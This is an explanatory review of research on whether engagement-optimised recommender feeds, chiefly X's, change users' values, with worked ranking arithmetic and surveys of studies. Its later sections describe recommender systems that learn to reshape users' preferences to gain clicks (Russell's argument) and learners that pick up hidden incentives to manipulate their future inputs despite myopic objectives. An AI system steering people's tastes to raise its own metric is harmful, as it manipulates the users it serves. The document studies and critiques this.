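# Do the metrics that platforms optimise change what their users value?

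## What do platforms optimise, and what would it mean to change a user's values?

Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and most other large online platforms hold far more material than anyone could look at, so they rely on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Engineers build these systems to maximise a number, usually a measure of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Platforms also show users numbers, such as like counts, follower counts and streaks (runs of consecutive days of use). Many people spend hours a day on these platforms, some from childhood. One worry is that this causes value drift, a lasting change in what a person cares about that comes from the platform's metrics.

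Nobody can test that worry without knowing what the platforms maximise and what would count as a change of values.

### How a feed is built

X is the best documented case, because the company has published much of its code, first in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and several times since. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what the 2025 version does when a user opens the "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would respond to each one. Filters, some applied before ranking and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. Finally, the software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

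To predict whether a user will engage with a post, platforms' models estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Similar" mostly means having a similar record of behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves data on more than half a million videos. The models look for patterns in these records, without engineers writing in any theory of what hooks people.

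Predictions alone can't order a feed, since one post may be likely to draw a like and another a reply. The platform has to decide how much each response is worth. It gives every type of response a weight, multiplies the weight by the predicted probability, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that this user will make the first type of response to this post, w₁ is the weight on that response, and so on for the other responses. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, which later behaviour can show to be wrong, while the weights are the company's own judgement. Because the formula only adds, a change in the probability of one response can be offset by a change in the probability of any other, at a rate fixed by their weights.

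X published a set of weights in August 2026, which Social Media Today listed. A like was worth 0.5 points, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Responses that signal displeasure carried large penalties: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose the system is scoring two posts for one user, a friend's photograph of a garden and a stranger's jibe about a politician. The probabilities below are invented, and higher than most real ones to keep the arithmetic readable. (On most platforms, according to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them.)

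| Response | Weight | Garden photo: probability | Points | Jibe: probability | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 5% | 0.2500 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.05% | −0.0215 | 0.2% | −0.0860 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0835** | | **0.1656** |

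The jibe scores about twice as high, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like the photograph. The order depends on replies. Without them, the photograph would score 0.0335 and the jibe −0.0844. But provocation can also lower a post's score. If the chance of a "not interested" tap on the jibe were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, its score would drop to 0.0796, below the photograph's.

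These weights change. In 2023 a reply counted for 13.5 points, while likes and reposts had the same weights as in August, 0.5 and 1. On the three positive rows alone, the jibe would have scored 0.70 and the photograph 0.19, compared with 0.275 and 0.105 under the August weights. A release in January 2026 left the weights out, "for security reasons" according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. The August figures are already out of date. The most detailed account of what replaced them is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by an X user, Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so it deserves some caution. On this reading, by early December 2026 a like had risen to 0.708 points and the penalty for "not interested" had reached −55.72 after four increases. X had also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies. According to its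 code, the ranking ignores predicted replies to any post with such a label, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was switched on. If it was, and if the jibe got the label, the jibe would lose its 0.25 points for replies and score below zero.

Even a full list of weights leaves a lot out. Narayanan notes in a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that the formula wasn't in the code released in 2023, because the company adjusts it too often to keep it there. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the 2025 code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release. So the example shows how the arithmetic works, but nobody outside the company can say what a real post would have scored.

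### Why the objective is usually engagement

Most of these companies make their money from advertising. A user who keeps coming back sees more adverts, so the company wants people to still be using the platform next month and next year. Software that has to pick a post in a fraction of a second can't use that goal directly, because nobody can trace next year's revenue back to a single post. It can use engagement, because every post in the feed produces an immediate record of whether and how the user responded. Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for the company's higher-level goals, and thinks it is the core of almost every social media feed, even where the code that calculates it is a small part of the system.

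Companies have chosen different proxies and changed them when they caused problems. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, but this led to many misleading thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with extra credit for videos that people watch to the end. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. It weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It kept the weight on comments high, which Narayanan suspects gave divisive posts a new advantage.

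In each of these cases the company swapped one measure of behaviour for another. In early 2021 Facebook instead trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". The model reduced the reach of objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

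Companies also have trouble noticing slow changes in their users. They usually judge a new ranking rule with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new rule and the rest keep the old one. Most of these tests are short, because a platform makes many other changes over six months and few product teams will wait that long for an answer. Facebook did run one long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A shift in users' values would presumably be slower still and might never affect the number of people opening the app, so a company could cause one without intending to or finding out.

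### Hidden objectives and visible scores

Users never see the score of 0.1656 in the table. It belongs to the ranking objective, the quantity the system is built to maximise. The like count under the post is a visible score, a number the platform displays. Public arguments about "metrics" tend to conflate the two, but they would have to change people through different mechanisms.

A ranking objective determines which posts people see. Someone who sees three hundred arguments a week and hardly any gardens might come to care about different things, without knowing that a formula exists. People who post can also be affected by a visible score, such as a like count. They see how well they did and may start to aim for a higher score, which is the first step towards what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A platform could hide every like count and still rank by predicted likes,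 or it could show the counts and order posts by time, so an experiment on ranking or visible scores provides little evidence about the other.

In practice the two overlap. A like adds to a count on the screen and also feeds the models that predict the next like. Under the August weights, though, a like counted for only a fortieth as much as a copied link, so a number that users watch closely had little direct effect on the ranking. Some people can also see the hidden objective. Social Media Today presented X's weights as advice to brands, and Bekavac and Mayer mention a small literature of notes by practitioners who search the code for ways to reach more people. Professional posters can treat the ranking formula as a target, much as an ordinary user might treat a follower count. What they post in response then appears in other people's feeds.

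### Behaviour, belief, preference and value

Suppose a nurse joins a video app to watch clips of birds. A year later she opens it twenty times a day, which is a change in behaviour. She has also come to think that crime is rising in her city, which is a change in belief. She now picks a clip of two strangers shouting at each other over a clip of a heron, which is a change in preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another. None of this shows that her values have changed. They would have changed if being admired had come to matter more to her and looking after people less, and if this showed on the ward and at home as well as on the app.

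A user's behaviour can change without any change in her values. Notifications can make her open the app more often while she wants exactly what she wanted before. A new belief can also change what she does, as when someone who has always cared about safety votes differently because she now thinks crime is up. Opinions about a party or a policy are the easiest to mistake for values because they are often strong and moral in tone, but each is about a particular thing. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in distinguishing attitudes and norms, which tend to belong to a context, from values, which apply across contexts, to friends and strangers alike.

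Schwartz's theory of basic values is the usual way to measure them. It defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, summarise how it developed. Schwartz's original version, in 1992, identified 10 values from a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries filled in. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues refined the list to 19, using a 57-item questionnaire and 6,059 people in 10 countries. The values fall into four groups:

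- **Openness to change**, which includes independence of thought and action, stimulation and pleasure.
- **Self-enhancement**, which includes achievement, power over people and resources, and "face", or public image.
- **Conservation**, which includes security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-transcendence**, which includes caring for people close by and concern for everyone else.

The groups form a circle, in which neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite ones, such as achievement and caring, are in tension. This structure is useful for studying drift because it gives researchers a pattern to expect from a real change. If a platform made achievement more important to people, caring should tend to become less important relative to it. If a study found every value rising at once, a change in how people fill in questionnaires would be the more likely explanation.

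The theory also makes the worry testable. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ranking by engagement gives prominence to short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. If exposure to such a feed changes people, pleasure and stimulation are the obvious values to check first. Visible scores seem likelier to affect achievement and face, if they change people at all. Both are guesses about the direction of change, but a questionnaire could check them.

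Values have to be measured with a questionnaire, or something like it, because it is hard to infer them from what people post. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people judge which of the 19 values appeared in 5,211 posts from X, and agreement was low. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. A language model agreed with people even less than people agreed with one another. People answering a questionnaire may describe the person they would like to be, but Schwartz found that their answers predict behaviour in settings as different as voting and cooperation.

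### What evidence of value drift would need

A study of value drift has to measure values at least twice, in the same people or in comparable groups. Time on the app and political opinions are not adequate substitutes, yet most of the research that people cite on the subject measured behaviour or opinion.

It also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Values can change because people grow up, have children, lose jobs or live through a pandemic. Heavy users may also have been different from the start, since people who already care about status have more reason to spend time where it is on display. Random assignment deals with both problems. Without it, researchers can follow the same people for years to see whether their platform use or their values changed first, or they can use an accident of timing, such as a feature that reached some regions before others. Both methods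 are weaker than an experiment, because something else may have changed at the same time.

A change in a user's values has to last. A person who has spent a week with a feed full of angry posts may answer a questionnaire differently because they are in a bad mood. Researchers would need to ask again months later, preferably after the feed has gone back to normal, to tell a new value from a passing state.

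The change also has to come from the metric. If volunteers give up Facebook for a month and their values shift, they have lost the ranking and the like counts, but also the news, the adverts, messages from relatives and the hour a day they spent on it. The result would be evidence about the effects of Facebook, or perhaps of the internet in general. A researcher can isolate the ranking objective by changing only the order of the same pool of posts, or isolate a visible score by hiding the number and leaving the feed as it is. The companies could run either experiment at huge scale. Outsiders can run a small version of the first, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did when they re-ranked volunteers' X feeds by values the volunteers had chosen, although they were testing whether people could recognise the result.

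A trial that met all these conditions could still understate a metric's effect on values. Experiments on individual users assume that one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's, which Narayanan considers plainly false for harms that fall on a whole society. Values pass between friends, so if a metric changed the people in the treatment group, their friends in the control group might change too, narrowing the gap between the groups. Researchers could get round this by comparing whole schools or towns, but that would cost far more.

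## Do people value what they engage with?

Ranking by engagement would serve users well if people engaged mainly with things they valued. A platform could then rely on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what users do, and wouldn't need stated preferences, which are what users say they want when asked. But a user who replies to a stranger's jibe about a politician may want to see more like it or may find it disgraceful, and the formula gives both replies the same credit.

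Researchers using several methods have repeatedly found a gap between what people engage with and what they say they value. The gap is clearest when politics is involved, but it is smaller and less consistent than headlines suggest.

### What X promotes and what its users value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they chose to follow. The sample was balanced by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants also reported their priorities among Schwartz's 19 values, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from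 a followed account more likely to appear in "For You", an effect they call amplification.

The researchers could then compare each participant's personal ranking of the 19 values with other rankings, such as one based on how often each value appeared in posts from accounts that person followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

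| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts by accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified (repeat study) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

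People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X's ranking then slightly favours content that doesn't match those values. Across all participants, the correlation between their values and amplification was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect appears mostly among Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in the main study and just above zero in the repeat, so the results don't show that X gives everyone the opposite of what they care about.

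Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking most amplified the conservation values of conformity to rules, security in society and tradition, and demoted caring, dependability and concern for everyone. This is surprising if you expect engagement to favour pleasure and novelty, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found to be the most prominent values in "For You" feeds in 2025. Both results can be right, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured everything in the feed, whereas Epstein and colleagues measured what the ranking added to the mix of posts from accounts people had chosen. Anyone looking for value drift on X should therefore check conservation values as well as pleasure and stimulation.

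### Why replies may be to blame

The lower rows of the table suggest an explanation. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values. Epstein and colleagues propose that people reply to posts they object to, that X's models count the reply as a sign of interest, and that the feed then shows them more posts they object to. Only 6.8% of the responses they recorded were replies, but in 2023 X's formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a rough guide, if 7 of every 100 responses were replies and the rest were likes, the replies would carry about twice the total weight of the likes.

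The arithmetic is plausible, but there is little evidence on replies. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies, divided between the parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's article about the study overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the figures above, that pattern appears only in replies, and only among Democrats.

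The gap between the parties could have another explanation. Posts that are popular across X tend to express values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. A model that learns from everyone's behaviour could therefore recommend such posts even to a Democrat who never replies to anything.

X has since changed its ranking. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026, saying that X no longer favours replies in this way, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier agreed that angry replies had caused people to see more of what angered them. In July, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which Bier said cut ragebait to around a tenth. The August weights still favoured replies over likes, though by less than in 2023. The correlations in the table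 describe the feed of autumn 2024, so they may not hold for the current one.

### What people say about individual posts

Someone can value tradition without wanting to read about it, so a clash between a feed and a person's values doesn't prove that they dislike the feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets themselves. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

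Users said they preferred the ranked tweets to those in a chronological feed, but only very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (s.d.), a unit based on how much the answers vary. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 s.d. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological one did.

The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 s.d. overall and 0.75 s.d. among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 s.d. each). The chronological tweets came from accounts that the same people followed, so following angry accounts does not explain the difference.

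Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

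Many tweets had tied scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility to the other side fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's ranking had chosen half of it. People who rejected hostile tweets from opponents might have accepted civil ones if the pool had contained any.

### Ideal feeds designed by young adults

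Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the question with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each type they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but their clicks and likes showed no such preference.

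In an interview, each participant then built a news feed from 15 real Facebook posts for one of three invented characters (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative). Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement. The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly shuffled feeds did. Most participants talked about accuracy and showing more than one side, and one put Fox News next to CNN on purpose. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which is some evidence against the fear that stated preferences lead to echo chambers.

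Some participants built a different kind of feed. Two decided to think like a company and chose posts that would keep people scrolling. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets to trust, and their feeds ended up close to the engagement ranking.

This study is better evidence of how people reason about a feed than of how often their behaviour and their wishes diverge. Kim and colleagues kept only people who showed a gap between the two, and even a small gap counted. Participants qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of post no more than one coin, when an equal split would have given each post 1.25. Kim and colleagues also balanced the pool of posts politically, which made a mixed feed easy to create. And people were choosing for somebody else, which probably made them more high-minded than they would be when choosing for themselves.

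### How more engagement can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill, so the host can't tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

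Their model turns this into a theory of feeds. It divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and whose preferences count as the user's real ones. A visit to the platform works as follows:

1. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self for as long as it wants to be there. After each item it wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it.
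2. Each item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
3. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self gets to decide whether to leave.

The reflective self therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user still sees p/(1 − p) more on average before reaching a moment when they can leave. This gives:

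items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 1.5 and the alternative use of the time is worth 1. The numbers below are invented, but the results follow from the formulas.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.900 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.0 |
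| More satisfying | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.900 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.0 |
| More compulsive still | 0.900 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4.0 |

Two changes to the original feed each lengthen the visit from 11 items to 14. One raises the user's benefit by more than a third, while the other cuts it by three-quarters. A company that measured only visit length would judge them equally successful.

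The last row shows what happens if the company keeps increasing p. With these numbers, every increase would look like an improvement until p passes 0.83. Beyond that point, the reflective self foresees that a visit will leave it worse off, so it stops opening the app, and engagement drops from a high level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to the heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

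This argument applies even to companies that aren't greedy. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy and fails only because it assumes that people choose what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that clicks and views mostly record fast reactions, so a model trained on them learns mainly about users' impulses.

Users could in principle influence what they are shown by avoiding content they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who tries this. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage and their impulsive self decides for how long, so steering the algorithm depends on how much weight the user gives to future visits, which is a lot to expect of a casual user.

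The model shows that users can engage more without benefiting more, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right, which is an open question in real life. Someone who plans to watch lectures but ends up laughing at cat videos may have a better evening than the one they planned.

### Feeds built from what users say

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them and rank posts by their answers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with Schwartz's values. In their first experiment, 141 people filled in a values questionnaire, and software re-ranked posts from their "For You" feeds on X by one value they had rated highly. Participants then saw the new top twenty posts next to X's top twenty, without labels, and were asked which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with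 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to ask for more or less of particular values. They recognised their feed 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% when they had moved one slider and 61.5% when they had moved several. People can therefore shape a feed by value and see the difference, but the difference is harder to see when they ask for several things at once, as most people presumably would.

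The order of the slider-built feeds had almost no relation to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence, since sorting posts by length would probably give a similar result. A more useful figure is the average correlation of 0.39 between slider settings and questionnaire answers among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. It suggests that what people want to see only partly overlaps with what they value, so the mismatch on X in 2024 can't be read directly as a measure of dissatisfaction. Neither experiment tested whether people would choose a value-ranked feed over X's for everyday use.

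*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to everyday use, with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and as they scroll, the extension shows them brief questions about whether a video fits. It then searches for and "watches" suitable videos in a background tab so that YouTube's own system learns the preference. If that doesn't work quickly enough, the extension inserts or removes videos itself.

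For ten days, eight people used Compass while seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. In the Compass group, 49.3% of videos matched something the user had asked for, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other seven people made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system existed. Most platforms' feedback controls also depend on users remembering them, which may be why so few people use them.

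Compass users also spent 58.7% of their watch time on videos they had asked for, compared with 21.0% in the other group. This was more than those videos' share of the feed, so people did watch what they had said they wanted when it was shown to them. Fifteen people from a university population can't establish much, and the preferences they wrote were mostly topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Still, the result suggests that stated preferences aren't just aspirations.

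### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say they prefer, for good reason. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises the literature as showing that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially acceptable answers, while choices involve real constraints and trade-offs. In a survey, anyone can assign coins to a science article without giving up anything or having to read it.

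People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of it than from information about the event itself. Recommender systems similarly predict one person's reaction from the reactions of similar people.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether this holds for films. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding a member's guess to all the machine predictions cut the error by 26%, so people evidently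 know things about their own taste that their records don't contain.

Members' guesses were not better on every measure. The trained recommenders did about as well at ranking a member's films, and as well or better on old films with many ratings. Ratings are also considered judgements, so the test favours considered guesses, and choosing a film is slower than scrolling, so the result may not hold for feeds. A bigger, practical problem is that members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, so a platform that relied on answers alone would know almost nothing about most of its users.

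Another objection is that people sometimes reply to a post because it offends their values. A woman who argues with a racist post because she cares about equality is acting on her values, but Epstein and colleagues' method would count the post as a mismatch. She might even want to see such posts so that she can answer them. The audit of Twitter is better evidence here because it surveyed users directly. On average, they wanted fewer of the political tweets that the ranking had chosen, though some users may want those arguments.

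The evidence on echo chambers conflicts. Twitter users' stated preferences filtered out their opponents, while the young adults in Kim and colleagues' study deliberately included both sides. This may be because the Twitter users were judging posts for themselves and the young adults were designing a feed for someone else. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" are a real danger, but speculated that many people would ask for variety if they stopped to think. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value down, so that nobody can turn it off completely.

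On balance, the evidence supports using both behaviour and survey answers. Behaviour is plentiful and a good guide to which topics interest a person, but it is least reliable for provocative posts. Survey answers are scarce but add information that behaviour misses. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already feed survey answers into their rankings and that doing so can help to keep users. Engagement still dominates those rankings, partly because there is so much more data on it.

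### What a single measurement leaves open

Epstein and colleagues measured their participants' values only once, and Milli and colleagues surveyed people about a single day's tweets. The Compass study ran for ten days, but it tracked what people wanted to watch, not what they cared about in life. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's preferences never change. All of this work concerns a gap between what people want or value and what their feeds show them, and that gap can persist for years without changing what they value.

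The gap is slight evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that X has made its users' values match the ones its feed amplifies, because Democrats' values did not resemble those. But researchers would also find a negative correlation if users' values had started even further from the feed's and moved part of the way towards them. Republicans' closer match is also ambiguous. The feed may have shifted their values, people with those values may have been more inclined to stay on X, or popular posts there may express what Republicans already believed. None of these studies has users' earlier answers, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

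## Why might maximising engagement change what users want?

A platform can raise engagement by finding posts that better suit its users' tastes. In principle, it can also change those tastes so that users engage more with the posts they see. Unlike the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, real people acquire new tastes, and software that picks hundreds of posts a day for someone may influence which tastes that person develops.

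### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), put forward a well-known version of this worry. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that the way to maximise clicks is not to show people what they already like but to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The argument has four premises:

1. Platforms' software picks posts to maximise clicks.
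2. The posts people see affect what they will click on later.
3. The software can get more clicks from people whose choices are predictable, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. The software learns which of its choices lead to the most clicks, including clicks that come later because the user has changed.

If all four premises hold, the software will learn to make people more extreme without anyone planning it. Russell blames such software for a resurgence of fascism and thinks it could help end the European Union and NATO. Those claims go far beyond the premises, which include no estimate of the effect's size.

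The argument applies just as well to watch time or X's weighted score as to clicks, so its dated premise about clicks hardly matters. The assumption that what people see affects what they want is also reasonable, though only experiments on real users can show how much.

The premise about predictability is weaker. Russell supports it with an aside that it is hard to imagine which articles die-hard centrists would reliably click on. But a keen birdwatcher may be as predictable as any extremist. A click-maximiser also needs people who will almost certainly click on some kind of post that it has in good supply. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform.

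Most of the technical work concerns the premise about learning. X's formula adds up the predicted responses to the post it is scoring and leaves out later ones, such as a click next month. A system like this is called myopic because it maximises only the next response. A long-horizon system maximises total responses over time, so it can gain by giving up a click today if this changes the user in a way that brings more clicks later.

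### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of posts about her hobby, however many she sees. At first she clicks on 25% of partisan political posts, but each one she sees raises that figure by 5 percentage points, up to 60%. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a feed of hobby posts with a feed of partisan ones.

| Posts shown | Chance of a click on the latest partisan post | Total clicks, partisan feed | Total clicks, hobby feed |
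| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 3.00 |

A myopic system would choose a hobby post every time, because 0.30 is more than 0.25, so the user would never acquire a taste for partisan posts. A system that planned three posts ahead would expect equally many clicks from either kind. One that planned four or more ahead would choose partisan posts and get 4.6 clicks over ten showings instead of 3.0. All of these systems maximise clicks and have the same information about the user, so the planning horizon alone determines what she sees and comes to like.

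Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much each click counts relative to the one before it. With a factor of 0, only the next click counts. If the posts in this example went on indefinitely, the partisan feed would win with any factor slightly above 0.5. The long-horizon systems in the simulations below used 0.99 and 0.999.

The user in the example is very easy to change. If each partisan post raised her chance of clicking on the next one by a smaller amount, g, the partisan feed would win over N posts only if

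g > 0.1/(N − 1)

as long as she stayed below the 60% limit. With a gain of a tenth of a percentage point per post, the system would have to plan more than 100 posts ahead before changing her was worthwhile. How far ahead a system must look therefore depends on how malleable people are.

The example also assumes that only partisan posts become more appealing as people see more of them. If hobby posts did too, at the same rate and up to the same limit, ten of them would bring in 4.95 clicks, and a system would choose them whatever its horizon. The user would still change, by becoming keener on her hobby. Russell's reasoning therefore implies that long-horizon systems have an incentive to push people towards whichever tastes are easy to acquire and bring in many clicks. Showing whether those tastes are politically extreme would take separate evidence.

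### How a training method can reveal an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that removing a system's incentive to change its users by making it myopic can be harder than it looks. Software, they note, can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They don't consider such shifts bad in themselves. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes.

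Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve a system's performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the way the system learns keeps the system from responding to it, and "revealed" if the system would learn to respond with enough training. A myopic recommender is meant to keep the incentive to change users hidden.

To test whether it stays hidden, they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player plays against its own past self. In each round the player cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so a player that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. They set the software to maximise its score in the current round only, so it should defect. Cooperation represents changing a user now to profit later.

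Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often began to cooperate, although the scoring hadn't changed. A learner that cooperated in one round started the next with an advantage, so the method was more likely to copy it.

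Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also failed the test, even without any copying. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial to find the actions that bring the most reward over time. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, but in three of five runs the software still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which scored 0, and defecting after defecting, which scored −0.5. As a result, it tended to attribute the effects of the previous choice to the current one.

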